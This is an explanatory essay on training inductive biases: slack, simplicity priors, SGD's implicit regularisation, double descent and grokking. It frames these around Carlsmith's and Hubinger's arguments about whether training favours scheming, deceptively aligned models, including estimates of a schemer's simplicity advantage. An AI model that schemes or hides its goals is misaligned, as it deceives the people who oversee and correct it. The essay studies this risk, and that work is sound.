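A small advantage in reward matters only if training is strict enough to respond to it. Carlsmith, in *On "slack" in training*, compares training with little slack to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to a firm where employees can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes make money. If an employee would earn slightly less than others, there is good reason to expect them to be gone from the first firm, but very little reason to expect that at the second. Carlsmith admits that he can't make the idea of slack much more precise and that it may turn out to be misleading.

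Slack may also change during training. Carlsmith has the impression that learning to predict text leaves less slack than later reinforcement learning, and he thinks developers could probably reduce it by training for longer on more data. He doubts that training will always be strict enough for the savings he estimates, 0.1% or 0.0001%, to matter. Larger influences, such as how much space a model gets for written reasoning or when developers stop training, could easily outweigh them.

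These effects are small compared with the uncertainty in published losses. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports final losses for models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with standard errors of 0.006 to 0.011 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The best 7-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.298 nats. Even if all of that loss came from a lack of depth, losing one layer in 1,000 would add less than 0.003 nats, under half the smallest standard error.

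An experimenter comparing two final scores would probably miss a difference of that size. SGD might still respond to it, because the effects of a small but consistent slope can add up over a million steps, while random fluctuations partly cancel. So the contributors-to-reward reading could be right about such cases even if nobody could confirm it from the scores.

### Simple rules and new examples

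Simplicity can also earn reward when capacity is plentiful, if training keeps supplying new examples. Suppose a network is learning to add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, which gives a million possible pairs. One version has memorised 10,000 answers and another has learned to carry digits. Both correctly answer every sum they have already seen. On a new batch drawn at random, the first version has memorised the answers to only about 1% of the sums, while the second gets all of them right.

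The update formula shows how this affects training. If batch $B$ is new, so that the current parameters $\theta$ don't depend on it, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}_B\left[\nabla L(\theta; B)\right] = \nabla \bar{L}(\theta)$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over everything the source of data could produce. With fresh data, SGD is therefore reducing the loss on examples that the network has never seen, and a rule that generalises has a real advantage in reward. An observer who compared the two networks only on past examples would see a tie and might wrongly conclude that SGD had an extra preference for simplicity.

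This advantage disappears when training keeps reusing the same examples, because the table then scores as well as the rule. Limited capacity can then favour the rule instead. When Morris and colleagues trained models on fixed sets of text, the models began to generalise only once the set was too large for them to memorise. They mention a theory that a full network has to share information between examples to save space. In the addition example, a complete table would need about 11 bits per answer, or about 3 million parameters in total if each stores 3.6 bits, while the number of parameters needed for the carrying rule doesn't grow with the number of sums.

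New examples don't help if the rules give the same answer on all of them. If colour and form always coincide in pictures of blue and red shapes, a model will earn the same reward for using either one, even after a million new pictures. In Carlsmith's example, a model gets reward for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only gold objects in training, a model that pursues anything gold earns just as much, however little slack there is. To reward the two models differently, developers would have to add, say, a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than the coins.

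The argument also assumes that the simpler rule generalises better. Simple rules often do well on new data because patterns in the world are often simple, but where the true pattern is complicated, an overly simple rule loses reward. Carlsmith adds that this reason to favour simplicity applies less well to goals. A model can be right or wrong about how addition works, but unless there are objective moral truths, there is no "true goal" for a simpler goal to match. A simple goal earns more reward this way only if it leads to better-rewarded behaviour on new inputs.

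### Rewarding speed directly

Developers can reward speed directly instead of relying on these indirect effects. They can set a time limit and give no reward for an answer the model hasn't finished by then. They can also use discounting, which multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step the model takes to earn it. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100.

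Length penalties are common in training language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), rewarding accuracy alone often makes this reasoning verbose. A simple penalty gives a reward of

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - c \times \text{number of tokens}$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports what happened with $c = 0.005$ when Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, trained on this reward. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, its average response to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4. Its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

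Training nevertheless increased the reward. The model's average score by the formula rose from $0.539 - 0.392 = 0.147$ to $0.356 - 0.147 = 0.209$, because it lost 0.183 through wrong answers but gained 0.245 by writing less. (This leaves out a separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model.) The contributors-to-reward reading easily explains this result, provided that "reward" means the whole formula and not just accuracy. It explains the result on MultiArith, a set of easier problems, less well. The same calculation gives a small fall there, from 0.77 to 0.75, so the model had shortened its answers to those questions slightly more than the reward justified.

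More selective penalties can avoid the loss of accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step of reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer and penalises the least useful steps most. This shortened the reasoning by 64.3% on average and improved accuracy by 5.7%. Other methods vary the penalty with difficulty. One, described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), has the model attempt each question several times and penalises length more on the questions it usually gets right. Carlsmith suggests using time pressure and limits on computation to put scheming at a greater disadvantage, but warns that such measures must not make models much less capable.

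A length penalty applies only to written reasoning. At 0.005 per token, ten extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.05, a twentieth of the reward for a correct answer. The penalty stays the same if the network takes ten extra internal steps to compute a single token.

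## Are simple functions favoured before training begins?

Spare capacity, new examples and length penalties can matter only through the score a model earns. But a new network starts with random parameters, before it has earned any score. If random parameters already tend to give simple functions, reward can't be the reason.

### From parameters to functions

The *parameter-function map* takes each list of parameters $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with them. Many lists can lead to the same function. If the starting parameters come from a distribution $p(\theta)$, the probability of starting with a particular function $f$ is

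$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta = f]\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $\mathbf{1}[f_\theta = f]$ is 1 if $\theta$ gives $f$ and 0 otherwise. This is the function's *volume*: the share of parameter space in which the network computes it, with likelier starting points counting for more.

Even a network with two parameters gives some functions more volume than others. Let it take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero. There are infinitely many pairs of weights, but they produce only six functions:

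| The output is 1 when | Weights that give this function | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| never | both negative | 1/4 |
| at least one input is 1 | both positive | 1/4 |
| the first input is 1 | $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| the second input is 1 | $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| only the first input is 1 | $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
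| only the second input is 1 | $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |

The imbalance grows quickly with the number of inputs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, cite a proof that in a network of this kind every possible number of 1s among the outputs is equally likely. With seven inputs there are 128 input patterns. The all-zero pattern always gives 0, so the number of 1s can be anything from 0 to 127, each with probability 1/128. Only one function never outputs 1, so its probability is 1/128. If all $2^{127}$ possible functions were equally likely, its probability would be about $6 \times 10^{-39}$.

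Whether the frequent functions count as simple depends on how you measure simplicity. "The first input is 1" is a shorter rule than "at least one input is 1", but it appears half as often. This small network favours only one kind of simple function, the kind that gives the same answer for nearly every input.

Volume is also roughly related to parameter simplicity. Suppose a function requires each of ten parameters to lie within a particular tenth of its range, while all the others can take any value. The function's volume is $10^{-10}$. If it constrained twelve parameters in this way, its volume would be $10^{-12}$. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters should therefore have a larger volume, as long as the unused parameters can vary without affecting it.

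None of this would happen if every list of parameters gave a different function. The classifier from the coloured-shapes example outputs a number, $w_c c + w_s s$, and no two pairs of weights give the same numbers on all pictures. Larger and smaller regions appear only when we group the pairs that give the same labels.

### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each, which could compute almost any function of seven binary inputs. A function here is a list of 128 outputs, one for each input pattern, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions (about $3 \times 10^{38}$). If all were equally likely, even ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

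In fact some functions came up again and again. In samples of up to ten billion draws, the function at rank $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

By this formula, the most frequent function appears in about 1.1% of draws and the tenth most frequent in 0.11%. Applied to all the functions, the formula gives probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude, though only the highest of these could be checked against the draws.

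Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity mainly by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how many distinct pieces a compression algorithm needs to rebuild a function's list of outputs. A repetitive list needs few pieces, so its complexity is low. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for a function, and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input.

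They found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. More probable labellings had a lower *critical sample ratio*, the share of images whose label would switch to the other class after a small change to the image.

When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on more complex targets, it made more mistakes on inputs it hadn't seen.

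### Is the theory behind this trivial?

The theoretical argument for expecting such a pattern is a bound that descends from a 1974 theorem by Leonid Levin:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a$ is 1, the upper bound on a function's probability falls by a factor of about a million for every 20 bits of added complexity. This is only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be rare.

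The idea behind the bound is that frequent things can have short codes. Once you know the network and the distribution of its starting parameters, you can rank all the functions by probability and give the likeliest ones the shortest codewords. A function with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a codeword of about 10 bits. A program that sets up the network and then reads the codeword can reconstruct the function, so

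$$K(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + c$$

where $c$ is the length of everything in the program except the codeword. Rearranging this gives $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$.

Carlsmith passes on a worry, from a summary he had seen, that the result is almost empty because its derivation works for any distribution over parameters. The code uses the network's own frequencies, which makes frequent functions easy to encode, so "simple" comes close to meaning "frequent". Carlsmith warns about this trivial kind of simplicity elsewhere. He notes that Mingard regards the result as non-trivial, but says he doesn't yet understand how it is.

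This criticism of the bound is largely fair. Mingard and colleagues themselves point out that the bound also holds for a uniform distribution, which favours no function. Valle Pérez and colleagues claim only that if a network favours some functions, those functions will be simple.

The constant is also a problem in small cases. Listing the outputs of a function of seven binary inputs specifies it completely and takes 128 bits, the same as 16 characters of text. A program that sets up a neural network and ranks its functions would not fit in 16 characters. So $c$ is larger than the whole range of complexities, and the bound rules out nothing. Theorists can remove most of the constant by measuring complexity relative to the network, but then the network helps to define what counts as simple, which brings back the original objection.

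The experiments are better evidence than the bound. A Lempel-Ziv algorithm compresses a list of outputs without using any information about the network that produced it, and the definition of volume doesn't require frequent functions to have repetitive outputs. Carlsmith also finds the experimental results more substantive.

### Networks that favour complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that frequent functions are not simple in every network, so they are not simple by definition. They gave many architectures random parameters and evaluated each network on a grid of inputs. For two inputs, the result can be drawn as a greyscale picture. They scored each function's complexity by how much high-frequency variation it contained, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by how well it compressed. The three scores agreed closely.

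Networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero) were almost all simple, whatever their depth and however large their parameters. With sine or tanh units, complexity rose sharply as networks got deeper or their parameters got larger. Two common components, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the internal values), pushed networks towards simplicity. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, pushed them towards complexity. Transformers with random parameters still produced sequences of low complexity.

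Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. With random parameters, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless because it had no preference about complexity. If gradient descent itself strongly favoured simple functions in every network, it would probably have helped here.

The starting preference also carried over into ordinary training. Architectures that computed complex functions with random parameters tended to compute more complex ones after training. This sometimes helped, as in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock), where the target is complex. Teney and colleagues report that adjusting the preference can also reduce a network's reliance on shortcuts, such as colour in the coloured-shapes example.

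So only some designs favour simple functions, but these include most of the successful ones. Researchers have kept the designs that work, and a preference for simplicity may be part of why they work.

### Does gradient descent follow the same odds?

A preference among random networks says little about trained ones if gradient descent overrides it. One way to check is to compare SGD with a procedure that draws parameters at random and keeps only the draws that fit the training data $S$. For every function that fits, this procedure has a probability of

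$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Fitting the data removes some functions but leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

Suppose the two-input network from earlier has to output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1). Two of its six functions fit: "at least one input is 1", with a prior probability of 1/4, and "the first input is 1", with 1/8. Among random draws that fit, two thirds will give the first function and one third the second. The two functions differ on (0, 1), which wasn't in the data.

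Gradient descent can give different odds. If training stops as soon as the network fits the examples, some runs end with "the first input is 1", because some start with that function. The usual loss for classifiers keeps falling as the network grows more confident, so if training continues with that loss, the example (1, 1) keeps increasing $w_2$. Eventually $w_2$ becomes positive, and every run ends with "at least one input is 1".

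Mingard and colleagues made the comparison for networks of a more practical size. In their main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They trained it a million times from different random starts, stopping each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They counted two runs as finding the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of 100 test images. By this definition, $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible functions fit the training data.

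Drawing random networks until one labelled 10,000 images correctly would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the random-draw probabilities with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of random networks that becomes exact as their width approaches infinity.

The two sets of probabilities were very similar. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under either method, and the two probabilities for each function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. SGD misclassified 1.88% of test images on average, compared with 1.61% for the simulated random draws. The methods also agreed well for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

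As an explanation, Mingard and colleagues suggest that a function with a very large volume probably also has a large basin of attraction, meaning that training leads to it from many starting points. They compare this with evolution, where a population is likely to reach first the molecular structures that random genetic sequences produce most often.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger takes these results to suggest that the inductive biases of deep learning come mostly from the distribution of the starting parameters and how these map onto functions. That is a reasonable summary of the main experiment, but the trained networks and the random draws agreed less when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The test error was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the random draws. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of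 the random draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

Even the close agreement is close only relative to a range of 30 orders of magnitude. A factor of ten is large for someone trying to predict which of two models training will produce, since it turns even odds into 91% against 9%. Defining a function by its labels on 100 ordinary test images also hides the differences that matter most in arguments about goals. A rule based on colour and a rule based on form would count as the same function unless some of the test images had swapped colours.

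### Training without gradients

When the training set is small enough, researchers can sample networks at random instead of estimating what random sampling would produce. Chiang and colleagues did this in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023). Their method, Guess and Check, draws random parameters until a network makes no training errors. The random networks generalised about as well as trained ones with a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture and that any bias of SGD is secondary.

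*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and traced part of the similarity to poor starting parameters. It compared 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When every parameter started as a random number between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, the trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the random ones 82.8%. Such large parameters make a network very confident as soon as it fits the data, so the gradient almost vanishes and training effectively stops. With standard, better-scaled starting parameters, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The scale made no difference to the random networks, because multiplying all the parameters in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change a ReLU network's labels.

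These figures roughly separate the effect of the starting preference from the effect of training. Guessing would score about 50%, so random networks that fit 16 images gain more than 30 points without gradient descent. Proper training adds 13.5 points, cutting the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%. The starting preference is real, but it is far from the full explanation in this experiment.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the training data. In almost all cases SGD moved to a network that did better on new images, though no better than if it had started from scratch. They trained without a weight penalty, so a penalty can't explain the improvement.

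It is harder to say whether this improvement counts against the contributors-to-reward reading. The random and trained networks had equal accuracy on the training images, but not equal loss. SGD could still lower the loss by moving the boundary between the classes further from the training examples, and it did. But any ReLU network that gets every training example strictly right can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by enlarging its parameters, without changing how it classifies any image. So a low loss doesn't require a boundary far from the training examples, and SGD may find one because of how it moves through parameter space.

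The results for wider networks support the same conclusion. Extra width improved the trained networks but generally didn't affect the random ones, and it didn't change how often a random network fitted the data. Teney and colleagues likewise found that width had no effect on the complexity of random networks. The benefit of extra width in these experiments therefore came from SGD.

The main conflicting result comes from Mingard and colleagues, who found that random draws from wide networks did about as well as SGD. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Peleg and Hein could use no more than 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed rises exponentially with the number of images (coin flips would label 32 images correctly about once in four billion attempts). Mingard and colleagues usually used 10,000, and the match between SGD and random draws became noticeably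 closer as they increased the number from 1,000 to 20,000. With plenty of orderly data, both methods make few errors, so SGD has less room to improve on the prior.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) continues work on the issue with a theoretical study. *Deep lifts* (2026) claims in its subtitle that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer". This is compatible with Peleg and Hein's results, since their random networks also generalised, though less well.

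The evidence on depth is less consistent. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, deeper random networks generalised worse and fitted the data less often, which they took as a sign that depth makes functions more complex. Teney and colleagues found that depth hardly affected the simplicity of ReLU networks. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, the preference for functions that give nearly the same answer to every input grows with depth.

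These findings may conflict less than they appear to. A network that tends to give every image the same label will rarely fit a training set with two classes, so a low chance of fitting could also mean that the network favours functions that are too simple. This alone wouldn't explain why the deeper networks that did fit also generalised worse.

### What kind of preference is this?

Random sampling provides the clearest evidence against the view that simple models are favoured only because they earn more reward. It accepts any network that fits the data, yet it finds simple functions far more often. The evidence for SGD is less direct, because it is a correlation between what SGD finds and what random sampling would find. Still, the preference for simple functions exists before any reward, so it belongs with the criteria other than reward.

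Random search also favours simple functions, so this preference isn't specific to SGD. A developer could weaken or reverse it by changing the architecture while keeping the same optimiser. SGD may therefore produce simple models without being the cause of their simplicity.

The distinction also changes how much a small saving matters. Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's simpler goal might save 50 bits, which is a negligible part of a model's capacity. But if prior probability halves with each extra bit, the same saving could make a model up to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as likely before training. An advantage that large could matter a great deal between models with equal reward, and perhaps even between models whose rewards differ slightly.

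There are good reasons to doubt that number. The calculation uses an upper bound on the probability in place of the probability itself. It also depends on the assumption that a rule about the outputs of small networks applies to the goals inside large ones. And developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned to predict text, so the relevant prior is the one produced by that earlier training.

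## Does the update rule favour some solutions when reward is equal?

Peleg and Hein's trained networks had a lower loss than the random ones, so higher reward might explain why they did better on new images. Isolating the effect of the update rule requires comparing solutions that earn exactly the same reward.

Take a model that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has a single training example: for the input $(1, 2)$, the correct answer is 5. The squared error and its gradient are

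$$L = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2, \qquad \nabla L = 2(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2)$$

The gradient points along $(1, 2)$ whatever the error, so each step changes $w_2$ by twice as much as $w_1$, and $2w_1 - w_2$ stays constant. Training that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends at $(1, 2)$, which has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the exact solutions. Training that starts at $(3, 0)$ ends at $(3.4, 0.8)$. Both solutions have zero loss, but for the new input $(1, 0)$ the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 3.4.

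Gradient descent keeps $2w_1 - w_2$ at its starting value, but a different update rule can reach a different solution from the same start. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Here that makes both weights move equally, so from $(0, 0)$ Adam ends at about $(1.67, 1.67)$. The data, loss and start are the same for both optimisers, and both reach zero loss, so reward can't explain why they end in different places.

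### The hidden penalty in finite steps

Step size makes no difference in this example because the gradient never changes direction. In most networks, the gradient does change direction. Infinitely small steps would follow the curved path of steepest descent, but a real step goes straight and leaves that path where it bends.

The size of the error is easy to work out. If an optimiser followed the exact path for a time $\eta$, it would move from $\theta$ to approximately

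$$\theta - \eta\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. One step of gradient descent goes to $\theta - \eta\nabla L$ and misses the last term. Now look for a slightly different loss, $\tilde{L} = L + \eta G$, whose exact path does end where the step ends. The added term moves the end point by $-\eta^2\nabla G$, so it cancels the unwanted term if $\nabla G = \frac{1}{2}H\nabla L$. The gradient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, so $G$ must be a quarter of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, and

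$$\tilde{L} = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

Barrett and Dherin derived this modified loss in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), and *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives the same formula for gradient descent. Finite steps behave as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes, and a larger learning rate strengthens the penalty. In the example above, the squared slope is always 20 times the loss, so the modified loss is $(1 + 5\eta)L$. This has the same downhill directions as $L$, so the step size didn't matter.

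It does matter in a model that multiplies its weights. Barrett and Dherin use one that outputs $abx$. Let the input be 1 and the correct answer 2, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 2)^2$. Every pair of weights with a product of 2 is a solution, and the modified loss is

$$\tilde{L} = L\left(1 + \frac{\eta}{2}(a^2 + b^2)\right)$$

From a start at $(3, 0)$, training ends here:

| Learning rate | Final weights | $a^2 + b^2$ |
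|---|---|---|
| infinitely small | (3.07, 0.65) | 9.85 |
| 0.1 | (3.01, 0.66) | 9.52 |
| 0.2 | (2.60, 0.77) | 7.35 |

Larger steps lead to a smaller norm, as Barrett and Dherin also found in their runs of this model. They point out that the penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. The penalty therefore can't rank one global minimum above another, but it changes the path training takes, and that change determines which solution training reaches.

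In experiments on networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, higher learning rates went with flatter solutions and lower test error. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly also improved test accuracy, which seemed to confirm that the implicit penalty was responsible.

### Training at the edge of stability

Later work suggests that the hidden slope penalty explains little of what large steps do. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* that the modified loss predicts gradient descent slightly better than the original loss early in training, but fails later, when most of the difference between real steps and infinitely small ones arises.

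What happens later depends on *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $S$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta S$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the network jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1 and each jump is bigger than the last. The jumps shrink only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

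Sharpness tends to rise as networks train. In one of Cohen and colleagues' runs, a small vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01 reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The jumps grew and the loss went up, but the sharpness then dropped below the limit and the jumps shrank. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, but the loss still fell in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

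The jumps themselves bring the sharpness down. Suppose the network is a distance $x$ from the valley floor at $w$, in the most curved direction $u$. The gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(w) + xS(w)\,u + \frac{x^2}{2}\nabla S(w)$$

As the network jumps back and forth, $x$ is positive about as often as it is negative, so the middle term averages out. But $x^2$ is never negative, so the last term adds up, and following it downhill reduces the sharpness. On average, then, the network moves according to

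$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. Cohen and colleagues call this smoothed path a central flow. The jumps grow until $\sigma^2$ is just large enough to stop the sharpness rising further. In tests on convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, the central flow closely predicted the long-term path of training, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted away from it. The networks were small, the training sets had at most about 1,000 examples, and every step used all of them. The predictions were less accurate at high learning rates and with the usual loss for classifiers.

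This work also casts doubt on the evidence from experiments with an explicit slope penalty. In one run, adding the penalty lowered the sharpness limit from 200 to about 78. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the lower limit, rather than the penalty itself, is why explicit penalties improve test accuracy.

The limit on sharpness does more than choose between solutions with equal reward, because it applies before the network has reached any solution. In the model that multiplies its weights, the sharpness of a solution is $a^2 + b^2$. A learning rate of 0.25 sets the limit at 8, so training can't settle at $(3.07, 0.65)$, where the loss is zero but the sharpness is 9.85.

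If training stopped at the bottom of a narrow valley, the resulting model would score as well as one from a wide valley of the same depth. Sharp solutions, which sit in narrow valleys, score worse on average during training because the next step moves the network up the side of the valley. A defender of the contributors-to-reward reading could cite that lower average, but it results from the size of the steps rather than from how well the model at the bottom performs.

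### How noise moves a network between solutions

The analysis so far leaves out the noise in SGD's batches. If a network fits every example exactly, every batch has a gradient of zero and SGD stops changing the network. Noise can keep changing it only if something, such as randomly varying labels, keeps the batch gradients from being zero.

In the model that multiplies its weights, each step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by

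$$1 - \eta^2(ab - y)^2$$

where $y$ is the label used for that step. Suppose the label is 2 on average but is randomly 1.5 or 2.5 each time. The product $ab$ then stays near 2, but the error never settles at zero, so the difference between $a^2$ and $b^2$ keeps shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.1, it halves at least every 280 steps or so. The weights drift along the set of solutions towards $(1.41, 1.41)$, which has the smallest norm and the lowest sharpness, 4.

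Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved more generally, in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, that SGD with noisy labels converges to a point where the loss plus a penalty on sharp solutions has zero gradient. The penalty's strength depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of noise. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) describes the same kind of slow drift for small learning rates. SGD first reaches the set of solutions, then moves along it in a direction that lowers a second quantity.

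According to *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), SGD favours solutions where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. These can be the sharper solutions if labels are noisier in some directions than in others. Four types of model ended up at sharper solutions as the label noise became more uneven. In the theory, this preference disappears when every step uses all the data, and in the limit of very small steps it only affects which of the solutions with the lowest possible loss SGD reaches.

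Noise doesn't help in every model. In the first example, with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, random labels would push the weights back and forth along $(1, 2)$ without changing $2w_1 - w_2$, so a network that started at $(3, 0)$ would never reach the smallest-norm solution.

### Is a small or flat solution a simple one?

These mechanisms favour small norms, flat valleys or steady gradients. None of them measures the length of a program or counts the parameters that an algorithm needs. The solutions to $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ show how far the measures can come apart:

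| Weights | Weights in use | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| (0, 2.5) | 1 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| (3.4, 0.8) | 2 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| (5, 0) | 1 | 25 | 5 |

The simplest solutions by parameter simplicity are $(0, 2.5)$ and $(5, 0)$, since each needs only one weight. Gradient descent from zero converges to $(1, 2)$, which uses both. Re-writing simplicity hardly distinguishes the four solutions, because a short program could write out any of them.

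Flatness has a different problem, which is that it can vary between weights that compute the same function. In the model that multiplies its weights, $(1.41, 1.41)$ and $(10, 0.2)$ both return twice the input, but their sharpness is 4 and 100. The code for that function is equally short in both cases. The preference for the flatter version is real, but it doesn't affect behaviour because both versions give the same outputs.

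The measures agree better when an algorithm leaves many parameters unused. Those parameters can shrink to zero, which reduces the norm. They can also vary freely, which makes the loss flat in those directions and increases the function's volume. A preference for flat solutions would then favour algorithms that need few parameters, as long as the parameters they do use aren't unusually large or sensitive.

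### Double descent

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger uses double descent to argue that inductive biases matter even in very large networks. Test error falls a second time among networks that already make no training errors, and he attributes this improvement to biases built into the architecture and SGD. He concludes that if SGD is biased roughly towards simplicity, larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones.

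Whether a larger model is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. A model with only $w_1$ must use a weight of 5, which gives a sum of squares of 25. Adding $w_2$ allows the solution $(1, 2)$, with a sum of squares of 5. Extra weights can't increase the smallest possible norm, because they can be set to zero. The larger model can therefore be simpler by norm, even though it has more parameters. Hubinger accepts that larger networks are more complex by parameter count. His claim is about their "essential complexity", which leaves out the noise in the weights, but he doesn't say how to measure it.

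One commenter on the post objected that double descent appears only when developers train for far longer than necessary. Developers usually stop once the error on held-out data no longer improves, and then larger networks do better, with no rise in error in between. The commenter accepted that double descent happens in some situations, but not that it happens in most realistic ones. In OpenAI's experiments, the rise was also clearest when some of the training labels had been made wrong on purpose.

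Even an uncommon effect can show that something besides the number of training errors influences the result. But networks with the same number of training errors may still differ in loss, and therefore in reward. Hubinger also needs Occam's razor to get from "generalises better" to "simpler". He writes that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalises better, it must be the simpler one. Someone who doubts that SGD favours simplicity has no reason to accept this.

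A commenter also argued that people in machine learning use "simple" to mean both smooth and short to describe, which are different properties. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. A weight penalty makes a network smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the parameters to fewer digits only shortens the description. So if SGD favours smooth functions, that is only weak evidence that it favours the compact, general-purpose planning that Hubinger worries about.

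The argument also applies less directly to language models. Another commenter pointed out that more data reduces the influence of inductive biases if the network stays the same size. Language models pretrain on far more text than they can store, so they never get close to zero training error during pretraining. Later training on a small set of examples matches double descent better.

### Grokking and the weight penalty

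Sometimes a network switches from one solution to another long after it has fitted its training data. In *grokking*, it first memorises the training examples and does badly on new ones. Then, after much more training, it starts getting the new ones right too. A standard task is modular arithmetic, such as addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the answers and the other computes them by a general rule. Raising the scores of the correct answers lowers the loss but requires larger weights, which the weight penalty discourages. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. Suppose memorising needs a squared norm of 100 to reach a certain score and the rule needs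 only 40. If the penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the squared norm and $\lambda$ is 0.001, memorising incurs a penalty of 0.05 and the rule 0.02. Training can therefore lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the rule and weakening memorisation, even though both circuits already give the right answers.

The switch happens late because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. In a simulation where the rule was more efficient than memorising but slower to learn, Varma and colleagues saw the test loss fall late. The test loss never fell when they made the rule less efficient than memorising, and it fell at once when they made the network learn both equally fast.

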